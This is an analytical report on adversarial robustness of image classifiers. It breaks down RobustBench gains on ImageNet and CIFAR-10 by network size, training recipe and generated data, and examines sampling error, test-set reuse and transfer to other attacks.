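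Within each family below, the training recipe is largely the same. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers.

| Family | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 26 million parameters, 41.78% | 104 million, 47.60% | 5.82 |
| ConvNeXt, Singh and colleagues | 29 million, 47.5% | 89 million, 54.4% | 6.9 |
| Swin, Liu and colleagues | 88 million, 56.16% | 197 million, 59.56% | 3.40 |
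| ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues | 89 million, 55.82% | 198 million, 58.48% | 2.66 |

Roughly doubling the size of Liu and colleagues' networks added about three points of robust accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet had to become about seven times larger for a similar gain. One plausible reason is that ImageNet has more images and classes, so a small network runs out of capacity sooner.

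The effect of the network's design is harder to isolate. In *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust networks, a small vision transformer scores 4.30 points higher than a ResNet-50 of similar size. An earlier comparison with matched training found a difference of only about one point. RobArch-L, a redesigned convolutional network, scores 48.92%, almost 11 points more than Salman and colleagues' WRN-50-2 after the same number of epochs and attack steps. But it has about 50% more parameters, and other details of its training may also have helped.

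The same design can score very differently depending on how it is trained. A Swin-B from 2022 is on the list at 38.30%, the one from *EasyRobust* scores 48.10% after 90 epochs, and Liu and colleagues' Swin-B scores 56.16% after 300. This range of almost 18 points is wider than any of the differences between designs above, so comparing two networks from different papers gives little evidence about which design is better.

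### Starting from an ordinary classifier

Singh and colleagues added the parts of a recipe one at a time and measured the effect of each. They kept the usual cross-entropy loss, so none of the gains below comes from a new loss. The table gives the robust accuracy of two small networks of similar size, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, with the standard input layers and with a new set called a convolutional stem.

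| Training | ConvNeXt-T | With new stem | ViT-S | With new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, cropping only | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + weights of an ordinary classifier | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting adversarial training from an ordinary classifier instead of random weights adds 4.5 to 9.9 points. Adversarial training on ImageNet is difficult and can fail completely from random weights. An ordinary classifier has no robustness, but its low clean loss helps in the first epochs.

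Extra photographs don't explain the gain, because the ordinary classifiers had learned from the same 1.28 million. Singh and colleagues also tried starting from weights trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 13 million images. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points in one run and fell by 0.3 and 0.4 points in two others. Xu and colleagues describe earlier work in which some kinds of large-scale pre-training gave no benefit and others lowered robustness. Ordinary pre-training on more images therefore doesn't reliably make a network more robust.

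Heavy augmentation distorts images at random, erases parts of them and blends them with others. It adds about five points to ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing to ViT-S, at least over 50 epochs. Earlier groups had avoided it because training collapsed or diverged. Singh and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a ConvNeXt from random weights, so the five-point gain also depends on starting from pre-trained weights.

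Longer training adds about two points to ConvNeXt-T and four to five to ViT-S. It came last in the experiment, after heavy augmentation had made the images harder to learn, so it might have added less on its own.

A standard ViT cuts the image into separate 16 × 16 patches and converts each into a list of numbers in one step. The convolutional stem replaces that step with four small overlapping convolutions, each of which halves the resolution. A ConvNeXt starts with 4 × 4 patches, so it needs only two convolutions. The change increases the number of parameters by at most 3.3%.

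The stem adds between 2.6 and 5.2 points for ViT-S, depending on the training, and at most one point for ConvNeXt-T. For the larger networks, it adds 2.56 points for ViT-B and 0.04 for ConvNeXt-B after 50 epochs. ConvNeXt already contains many convolutions, which may be why the stem helps it less.

Together, the four changes raise ConvNeXt-T from 37.1% to 49.5% and ViT-S from 31.8% to 48.1%. Extra computation explains only part of this. With 50 epochs and two attack steps, a ConvNeXt-T without the new stem reached 46.5%, compared with 44.4% for the one from the XCiT paper, and used 150 passes through the network per training image instead of 220. That count excludes the ordinary training that others had already done to produce the starting weights.

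Liu and colleagues reached almost the same result by training for longer. Their ConvNeXt-B scores 55.82% after 300 epochs with three attack steps, and Singh and colleagues' version with the stem scores 56.14% after 250 epochs with two steps. Liu and colleagues did not use pre-trained weights, according to a later comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues. Pre-training may therefore mostly shorten adversarial training, but the two networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

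### Testing at a higher resolution

RobustBench entrants choose their image resolution, and that choice alone can add more than a point of robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained all their networks at 224 × 224, then tested them at other sizes without further training. Testing at 256 × 256 raised ConvNeXt-B with the stem from 56.1% to 57.3% robust accuracy and from 75.9% to 76.9% clean accuracy. Every network they tested did best at 256 or 288.

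The network classifies clean images better at the higher resolution, and at 4/255 this outweighs the advantage that a larger image should give the attacker. At 256 × 256 the attacker has 31% more pixels to change and may change each value by as much as before. At 8/255 the gain in robust accuracy at 256 × 256 shrinks to 0.6 points, and at 320 × 320 the network loses 2.5 points.

When entries differ only slightly, resolution therefore matters as much as training. Singh and colleagues' largest network, a ConvNeXt-L, is listed at 57.70%. In their comparison, Wang, Li and colleagues also give it a score of 59.4% at 320 × 320, almost level with the record.

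### Masked-image pre-training

The current leader uses a different kind of pre-training, called MIMIR. In standard masked-image pre-training, a network sees part of an image and learns to reconstruct the rest without labels. MIMIR hides 75% of the patches and adds an adversarial perturbation to the visible ones, and the network learns to reconstruct the original, unperturbed image.

The network has two parts. An encoder e turns the visible patches into features z, and a decoder d turns the features back into an image. Pre-training minimises

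$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,\; d(z)\big) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z), \qquad z = e(x+\delta)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the original image x and the reconstruction. Because there are no class labels, the attacker chooses δ to maximize this difference. I, the mutual information, measures how much information the features contain about the attacked image, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The first term trains the encoder to keep the information needed to rebuild the clean image, and the second trains it to discard the rest, including the perturbation. Afterwards, Xu and colleagues replace the decoder with a classification layer and fine-tune the network.

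The leaderboard provides little evidence that MIMIR raises robust accuracy. MIMIR's Swin-L scores 0.12 points higher than Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, a difference of six of the 5,000 test images, which is well within sampling error. With the smaller Swin-B, MIMIR scores 55.90%, which is 0.26 points, or 13 images, lower than theirs. MIMIR may still save computation, because the encoder processes only a quarter of each image during pre-training.

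### A billion web images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended adversarial training far beyond ImageNet's own photographs. Its framework, AdvXL, reduces the computation enough to train on billions of samples, counting each use of an image as one sample. Most of the training uses small images and a weak attack. A short second stage uses full-size images and a stronger attack.

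The ImageNet tests of this design used a ViT-B. By default, the first stage uses 112 × 112 images and one attack step, and the second uses 224 × 224 images and three attack steps. The robust accuracies below were measured with 20-step PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give somewhat lower figures.

| First stage | Second stage | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, one step | three steps | 75.5% | 54.5% |
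| 112 × 112, one step | three steps | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 × 112, three steps | three steps | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 112 × 112, one step | one step | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112 × 112, one step | none | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Shrinking the images cuts the computation for the first stage by three quarters and lowers robust accuracy by two points. Hiding three quarters of each full-size image saves about as much computation but lowers robust accuracy by 5.2 to 8.0 points, probably because shrinking preserves more of the content. A stronger attack in the first stage does not help. The second stage adds 13.2 points, and Wang, Li and colleagues found that using the same computation for a longer first stage worked much less well.

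Web images usually come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with their descriptions. The text encoder stays fixed and turns each caption into a vector v. The image network learns to produce a vector u that is close to the vector for the right caption and far from the others in a batch of n pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}\right]$$

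The first term is small when caption i is much closer to its own image than to the other images in the batch, and the second is small when image i is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions. The network also learns τ, which controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. As in other adversarial training, the attacker perturbs the images to raise this loss.

### Separating size, images and training length

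The next table shows the results when Wang, Li and colleagues enlarged the network, the dataset and the number of training samples. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger versions of ViT-B. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B contain about 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Robust accuracy is again measured against 20-step PGD.

| Network | Images added to ImageNet | First-stage samples | Clean | Robust |
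|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

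The ViT-L rows show the separate effects of extra data and longer training. Adding ImageNet-21k without training for longer raises robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and training on roughly three times as many samples adds another 2.2. Singh and colleagues had found that using ImageNet-21k for ordinary, non-adversarial pretraining made no difference. Extra images seem to help much more when the network learns to resist attacks on them than when it only learns to classify them.

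A larger network helps more when there are more training images. Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H adds 0.2 points when training on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21k and longer training. The best design also depends on the amount of data. ConvNeXt-B is 1.7 points ahead of ViT-B when both are trained on ImageNet, while ViT-L is 3.7 points ahead of ConvNeXt-L after training on LAION-400M.

The largest gain, 7.7 points of robust accuracy between the two later ViT-H rows, is the hardest to divide among its causes. In the second of these rows, the network trains on over six times as many samples, from a far larger collection, and learns from captions as well as labels. No experiment varies these changes one at a time.

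Wang, Li and colleagues trained their final model, ViT-g, which has about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B and ImageNet, finishing with a short stage at 336 × 336 resolution. It scores 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. A ViT-H trained in the same way scores 69.8% under AutoAttack, so the larger network adds only 1.2 points. Most of the lead over earlier work must therefore come from the images and the training.

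AutoAttack makes ViT-g mislabel 15% of the test images that it labels correctly without an attack, compared with 25% for Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. ViT-g scores 11.4 points higher than Swin-L but took about 12 times as much computation to train. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the low-computation first stage.

The network's developers measured the 71.0% themselves. They ran AutoAttack on the same 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses, so their test matches the leaderboard's. The network is missing from Croce and colleagues' model list of May 2026, but that list omits a few models from the full leaderboard, so the leaderboard may still include it.

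Some independent evidence suggests that AdvXL networks are robust. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) used them as the image encoder in a captioning model. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, an attack at 4/255 lowered the caption score from 121.30 to 12.86. With the largest AdvXL encoder, the score fell only from 108.42 to 95.52. The task and attack differ from those behind the ImageNet score, so this result supports the general claim but can't confirm that exact score.

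### The record in 2025 and 2026

The May 2026 list has 29 adversarially trained ImageNet models, none from a paper first published in 2025 or 2026. Its best score has barely changed since February 2023, rising by 0.12 points. If AdvXL, which is not on the list, is included, the record rose by more than 11 points in 2024, to 71.0%. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of a limit at 5.12 billion samples. Their result shows that the score was still rising with more images and computation in 2024, but not that it has risen since.

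## How can the CIFAR-10 rise be divided among its causes?

To divide the 29.67-point rise among its causes, we need a chain of networks from the 2017 baseline to the 2024 record, with as few changes as possible from each network to the next. In the example below, generated images and the longer training that goes with them account for 13.55 points, nearly half of the rise. Other chains give different shares, because the effect of each change depends on which changes came before it.

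### Four steps from 44.04% to 73.71%

The scores come from RobustBench. None of these networks used real images from outside CIFAR-10.

| Network | Robust | Gain (points) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 44.04% | – | – |
| Rice and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | 53.42% | 9.38 | early stopping, wider network |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 3.72 | better training recipe, larger network |
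| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 13.55 | generated images, longer training |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 3.02 | more images, more computation, larger network |

### What else changed at each step

Rice and colleagues stopped training early, but their network also had about four times as many parameters as the baseline. Results from Gowal and colleagues help separate the two changes. Their WRN-28-10 is smaller than the baseline but scored 50.80% with plain PGD training, so 6.76 of the 9.38 points did not require a larger network. Enlarging it to a WRN-34-20 added 2.11 points. The remaining 0.51 points are the difference between that WRN-34-20 and the one Rice and colleagues trained. Rice and colleagues chose their stopping point on the test images, which may explain part of that difference.

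Early stopping probably accounts for most of the 6.76 points, but the training code and the number of attack steps changed too. A ResNet-50 from the Robustness library, which Mądry's laboratory released in 2019, scores 49.25%. The laboratory apparently gained about five points in two years without a new loss function or more training images.

The step to 57.14% is easier to divide. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-34-20 scored 56.82% with their full recipe, so the recipe added about 3.40 points and the larger network added the other 0.32. In separate tests on a WRN-28-10, TRADES added 1.11 points, weight averaging 1.41 and the SiLU activation function 0.80. These sum to 3.32 points, close to the full recipe's gain.

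The step to 70.69% keeps the same architecture, but Wang and colleagues also used label smoothing, larger batches and a different learning-rate schedule. Another of their WRN-70-16 networks, trained with one million generated images for 400 epochs, scored 65.54%, and a third, trained with five million for 800 epochs, scored 67.92%. The first million images therefore brought 8.40 points, most of the gain. Rebuffi and colleagues found that longer training without generated images does not help.

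The learning-rate schedule is hard to hold fixed in such a comparison, because using the newer schedule for both networks would have put the one without generated images at a disadvantage. When Gowal and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, as Wang and colleagues later did, plain PGD training lost 3.31 points without extra images but only 0.54 with them.

In the final step, the network grew by 37%, the number of images processed in training rose about fivefold, and the generated images improved slightly. Bartoldson and colleagues provide a way to estimate the separate effects in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted this formula to the test loss L of networks of many sizes:

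$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images processed in training, and B′ and E′ depend on image quality. With the paper's fitted constants and its conversion from loss to accuracy, the larger network should add about 0.35 points, the additional images about 2.5, and better image quality roughly 0.1. The total is close to the 3.02 points observed, so most of this step probably came from the images and the longer training. However, the formula adds the effects of network size and images on the loss, so it leaves out any interaction between them.

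Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WRN-82-8 with about the same computation as Wang and colleagues' network. It scored 71.59%, 0.90 points higher, with less than a third of the parameters. A smaller network can therefore be a better use of a fixed amount of computation, even though larger networks score higher when the images and training length stay the same.

### Why the order matters

Rebuffi and colleagues trained two sizes of network with and without 500,000 real images, using CutMix augmentation each time:

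| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With real images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 57.50% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16 | 60.07% | 66.56% |

Together, the two changes add 9.06 points. If the larger network comes first, it adds 2.57 points and the images then add 6.49. If the images come first, they add 4.56 points and the larger network then adds 4.50. Each change adds 1.93 points more when it comes second. No measurement can assign those 1.93 points to one cause, because they appear only when both changes are present.

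This interaction depends on the data augmentation. With ordinary cropping instead of CutMix, the larger network added 2.73 points without real images and 2.83 with them, so the order of the two changes hardly mattered.

Early stopping and generated images overlap much more, because both address robust overfitting. On Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, early stopping adds 9.08 points if it comes first, and 50 million generated images then add another 10.16. In the opposite order, the images add 19.22 points and early stopping adds 0.02. The four-step chain puts early stopping first, which gives it the most credit possible.

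### Averaging over the possible orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, averages each cause's gain over every possible order. For a cause i in a set of causes F, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

Here v(S) is the robust accuracy with only the changes in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those changes come before i. With two causes, each one's share is the average of the gain from adding it first and the gain from adding it second. In the table above, the larger network's share is about 3.5 points and the real images' share is about 5.5.

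Rebuffi and colleagues also tested all eight combinations of a larger network, CutMix and a million generated images. Together, the three changes raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 64.20%, or 9.76 points:

| Change | Gain if added first | Gain if added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 2.73 | 3.47 | 2.97 |
| CutMix | 3.06 | 0.62 | 1.71 |
| Generated images | 6.29 | 4.13 | 5.08 |

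CutMix seems to help slightly more than a larger network when each is the only change, but it adds little once the larger network and generated images are in place. The gain from generated images also includes any effect of longer training and larger batches, because Rebuffi and colleagues used those only when they added images.

The Shapley value is fair in the sense that the shares add up to the total, causes with identical effects get identical shares, and a cause that never changes the score gets nothing. But splitting joint effects evenly is still a convention. The shares also depend on how one defines the causes, and counting longer training separately from generated images would change all of them.

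### A chain through real images

Another chain starts with Gowal and colleagues' plain PGD network at 50.80%. Adding 500,000 real images raises robust accuracy to 58.41%, their improved recipe raises it to 62.76%, and a WRN-70-16 raises it to 65.87%. CutMix and longer training bring it to 66.56%. Wang and colleagues' generated images then replace the real ones, and the final step is the same as before.

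| Cause | Gain, generated images only | Gain, real images first |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 10.67 | 11.80 |
| Added images and longer training | 13.55 | 11.74 |
| Larger network | 2.43 | 3.11 |
| Final step, several causes | 3.02 | 3.02 |

"Training recipe" here covers the stopping rule, the loss, weight averaging, the activation function, augmentation and differences in code. In the chain through real images, the recipe and the added images contribute almost equally before the final step, but that depends on which changes count as part of the recipe. Gowal and colleagues' improved recipe included a better selection of real images and a larger share of them in each batch, which added 0.71 and 0.95 points in separate tests. Counting both as effects of the images would raise the images' contribution to about 13.4 points.

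### A range for each cause

The ranges below cover both chains and different positions for early stopping. They use Bartoldson and colleagues' formula to divide the final step. If the images come before early stopping, up to 6.76 points move from the recipe to the images. The last column moves half of that, as the Shapley value would if early stopping accounted for all 6.76 points and gave no benefit once there were enough images. The upper limit for size uses the 4.50-point gain with CutMix and real images.

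| Cause | Range (points) | Early stopping averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 4–12 | 7–8 |
| Added images and longer training | 14–23 | 18–19 |
| Larger network | 2.5–5 | about 3 |

The values in a row cannot be chosen independently, because the three shares must add up to about 29.67. Added images and the training they make worthwhile have the largest share in every version, although their lead over the recipe is small at one extreme. Network size has the smallest share in nearly every version. The limits are rough because they combine results from different groups and from networks of different sizes.

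### Published decompositions

The closest published work to a full decomposition is *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, which trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. The networks differed in loss, size, activation function, number of attack steps, weight averaging and whether they were trained with a million generated images. The paper then fitted a regression made of many small decision trees to predict robust accuracy from these choices. The regression accurately predicted the scores of networks left out of the fitting, and relied most on generated images, the loss and the number of parameters.

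The regression ranks generated images high, which agrees with the ranges above. It also ranks the loss high, which is more surprising because TRADES adds only about one point in matched tests. But the importance scores measure how much each choice helps prediction across the networks tested, so they are not shares of the 29.67 points. The training runs also used weight averaging at 400 epochs but not at 100, so the regression cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of longer training.

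The same experiments support the view that the causes interact. When networks were trained without generated images, robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and weight averaging. Adding generated images made these choices matter less and network size matter more.

Much can also depend on implementation. The team rebuilt a published recipe for a WRN-70-16 with a million generated images and got 59.92%, compared with the reported 63.58%. They used a slightly different activation function, but checked their code and settings and did not find the cause. This 3.66-point gap is larger than the whole final step from 70.69% to 73.71%. Any chain of comparisons between networks from different groups could therefore assign several points to the wrong cause.

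*MultiRobustBench* (2023) examines network size, added images and early stopping separately, using several kinds of attack. Adding a million generated images improved average robustness but helped more against some attacks than others. The shares above may therefore apply only to the L-infinity attacks on this leaderboard.

### The missing experiment

Training networks with every combination of recipe, image set and network size, and testing them all with the same attack, would mostly settle how to divide the rise among these causes. Rebuffi and colleagues' eight combinations come close, but they all start from a 2020 recipe and use at most a million generated images. A minimal version would compare the 2017 recipe with the 2023 one, CIFAR-10 alone with 50 million generated images, and a WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16. Training each combination three times would produce 24 networks and allow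 an estimate of how much results vary between runs.

Running this grid would take a lot of computation but is feasible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the number of operations in training as 7,822 times the number of parameters times the number of images processed. With 200 epochs for the runs on CIFAR-10 alone and 2,000 for the others, the grid would need about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, slightly more than the roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> their record network needed. Tuning each combination would take more computation, but without tuning, the comparison would favour whichever networks the chosen settings suited. Saving both the final weights and the weights that did best on held-out images would also show the effect of early stopping in every combination, with no extra training.

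## Do the gains hold outside the benchmark?

Every score behind the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the same 10,000 test images and the same kind of attack. Between two thirds and four fifths of a gain on CIFAR-10 remains when researchers attack other images in the same way. Much less remains against most attacks that change images in other ways.

### Sampling error

If a network resists attack on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that score is

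$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.46 points for a score of 70% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 images and 0.69 points for a score of 60% on the 5,000 ImageNet images. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so for a CIFAR-10 score of 70% it is probably between roughly 69.1% and 70.9%.

Two networks tested on separate sets of 10,000 images would each have this error, and the standard error of their difference would be 0.65 points. But the leaderboard tests all networks on the same images, which allows a tighter comparison. If b is the number of images that only the first network gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, then

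$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

When two networks are tested on the same images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If the networks disagree on 900 of the 10,000 images, the standard error of that difference is 0.30 points, less than half the 0.65 points calculated by treating the scores as independent. The scores of the networks from Peng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues differ by 38 images, which is more than two standard errors only if the networks disagree on 361 images or fewer. The leaderboard gives only total scores, but anyone could count the disagreements using the published weights.

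Amini and colleagues originally reported that MeanSparse raised a Swin-L's ImageNet score from 59.56% to 59.64%, a gain of only four images in 5,000. Even if the two networks disagreed on only those four images, all four would favor the same network by chance one time in eight. The choice of attack affects this model's score far more. Bunzel still lists it at 62.12%, 3.2 points above its current leaderboard score.

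Sampling error can't explain the whole CIFAR-10 rise. The 29.67-point increase has a standard error of 0.66 points, even if the scores are treated as coming from separate sets of test images. Comparing methods instead of individual networks adds another source of error, because retraining with the same method gives a different score. When Pan and Yao trained a network three times with each method, the standard deviation of the AutoAttack scores was 0.15 points for PGD training with averaged weights and 25.27 points for ELLE, an unstable fast method.

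### One test set, used many times

Researchers have compared methods on these 10,000 test images for years, and some, including Rice and colleagues, also used them to choose a checkpoint. The formula for the standard error assumes that nobody used the images to choose the network, so it doesn't account for this selection. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. If all 98 networks on the CIFAR-10 list had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best would score about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.15 points, too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because networks tend to fail on the same difficult images.

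The effect of repeated tuning on scores is harder to bound, because each new method builds on choices that earlier groups made partly by test score. The best check is to test on new images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks on two newer test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, each with 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the same source as CIFAR-10's. On both sets, a linear fit to the CIFAR-10 scores explained 99% of the variation in the new scores (R² = 0.99).

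This is good evidence that tuning has not substantially changed the ranking. If some groups had badly overfitted the old test set, their networks would fall well below the line. However, inflation that grew steadily with the score would only change the line's slope. With 2,000 images, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the new sets can't rule out a small bias in any one network. Networks trained on extra photographs from Tiny Images may also have trained on some of the new test images, unless their developers removed them.

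### Other kinds of images

The two newer test sets are part of a larger study of 706 networks, 187 of them published models and the rest trained by Li and colleagues. The study covers 23 changes to the test images. For CIFAR-10, these include two further collections, one of scaled-down ImageNet photographs and one of artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. The study also includes 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Every attack uses the usual limit of 8/255. To test so many networks, Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and generally gives scores within half a point of AutoAttack's.

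Robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average for the CIFAR-10 networks, and by 38 on the artistic pictures. But networks with higher CIFAR-10 scores still did better. If R is a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, the fitted lines are

$$R_{\text{collections}} = 0.64\,R - 6.30, \qquad R_{\text{corruptions}} = 0.79\,R - 4.16$$

The rise from 44.04% to 73.71% corresponds to a gain of 19.0 points on the other collections (from 21.9% to 40.9%) and 23.4 points on corrupted images (from 30.6% to 54.1%). The figures for the other collections and corrupted images are estimates, because the 2024 network came out after the study and scores slightly higher than any network in it.

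Li and colleagues also extended the trend lines to a network with perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It would average only 66% over the other collections and the corruptions, and the same calculation for ImageNet gives 43%. These limits suggest that benchmark gains may carry over only in part, but they are uncertain as forecasts because they assume the trend stays straight far beyond the measured scores.

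Some methods rank much lower outside the benchmark than on it. The network from *Helper-based Adversarial Training* ranks 22nd on CIFAR-10 but 57th when Li and colleagues average its results over other images and other attacks. It loses 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contain Gaussian noise, while the average loss is 9.

Adversarial training does not always help on images altered by something other than an attacker. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly labels 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, while three robust networks score between 22.0% and 38.8%. But averaged over all corruptions, Rebuffi and colleagues' record network of March 2021 scores 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network, although it is also larger and was trained on more images. Networks designed specifically for corruptions reach 92.78%.

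On ImageNet, even the average is slightly worse. Salman and colleagues' robust WRN-50-2 scores 36.09% on corrupted images, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) and found that, for a given architecture, training that improved robustness to attacks tended to reduce robustness to natural changes. This is compatible with the lines above, which compare robust networks with one another, always under attack.

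### Do generated images give away the test set?

Generated images account for much of the rise, so any bias they cause would matter a great deal. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that a very large generated set contains near-duplicates of the test images and so gives the network an "Implicit Information Advantage". They support this with three findings:

1. Generated training sets are more similar to the test set than CIFAR-10's own training set is.
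2. The test images that benefit most from generated data are those with the highest similarity scores.
3. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test images, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

Pan and Yao cite the paper as a reason for banning generated images from their benchmark. But they co-wrote the paper, so the citation is not independent support.

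The first finding would be expected even without a leak. If a generator produces a thousand times as many images as the training set holds, some will be closer to any given test image simply because there are more of them. The same would be true of a new photograph never used for testing. In that case, the network has learned something useful about the whole distribution, not just about the 10,000 test images. The second finding may also have an ordinary cause, since a generator produces more images of common kinds, and these probably help most on common kinds of test image.

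The third finding is more striking but harder to interpret. Picking generated images by their similarity to the test set means using the test set to choose training data, which developers of the record networks did not do. In a related experiment, Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million generated images into ten groups by how easily a classifier could tell them from real ones, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic. Some of the benefit that Pan and colleagues attribute to similarity could therefore come from realism.

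The results of Li and colleagues are a more direct check. Two networks can have the same CIFAR-10 score even though one trained on generated images and the other on photographs. If generated images inflated only the CIFAR-10 score, the first network should do worse on other images. In the table, "other images" is the average over the other image collections and the corruptions, and "other attacks" is the average over six attacks that the networks did not train against.

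| Network | Added images | CIFAR-10 | Other images | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 52.68% | 31.68% | 26.54% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | real | 66.03% | 42.58% | 34.00% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | generated | 66.24% | 42.76% | 33.65% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | real | 66.79% | 42.60% | 33.65% |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | generated | 70.76% | 44.49% | 35.80% |

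The two networks from Gowal and colleagues score nearly the same on CIFAR-10, and the one trained on generated images does just as well on other images. In separate experiments, Li and colleagues found that adding real or generated images to the training data raised robustness on other images by more than expected from the higher CIFAR-10 score alone.

The last row fits the inflation claim slightly better. Wang and colleagues' network leads Rebuffi and colleagues' by 3.97 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.89 points on other images, where the usual trend predicts about 2.8. Roughly 1.3 points of its lead may therefore be specific to CIFAR-10, though a gap this small could have other causes. A better test would select generated images by their similarity to half of the test set and measure the gain on the other half. If the gain were equally large on both halves, near-duplicates would not explain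 it.

### Larger budgets and other attacks

Robustness to one threat model does not guarantee robustness to another. The L2 threat model limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, usually to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can change all 3,072 of them by that amount, which gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. But an L2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which is far above the L-infinity limit.

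Li and colleagues took networks trained to resist perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them against six other attacks. The last column gives R² for a linear fit that predicts each result from the usual CIFAR-10 robust accuracy.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 12/255 | every pixel value, by up to 50% more than usual | 0.98 |
| ReColor | colours | 0.83 |
| L2, 0.5 | pixel values, within a limit on total size | 0.74 |
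| PPGD | the image, within a limit on perceived difference | 0.29 |
| StAdv | the positions of pixels | 0.10 |
| LPA | the image, within a limit on perceived difference | 0.02 |

Models with higher leaderboard scores are reliably better at resisting attacks with larger budgets, so the gains are not specific to 8/255. (At larger budgets, some attacked images may no longer look like their original class.) But the score barely predicts resistance to LPA or to small shifts in pixel positions. Ten extra points on the leaderboard are associated with an average of about 6.6 extra points against the L-infinity and L2 attacks, but only 3.7 against the other four.

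Li and colleagues did not test L1 attacks, which limit the total change across all pixels. These attacks can make large changes to a few pixels, so training against attacks that change each pixel only slightly probably helps less against them.

The training methods carry over better than the trained networks do. Developers could apply most of what they had learned about L-infinity training to L2 attacks, but they had to train new networks. On the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for L2 attacks, much the same methods raised the best score from 69.24% in September 2019 to 84.97% in February 2023. A WRN-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues scored 74.50% without added images and 80.53% with real ones, and Wang and colleagues reached 84.97% with generated images and the same architecture.

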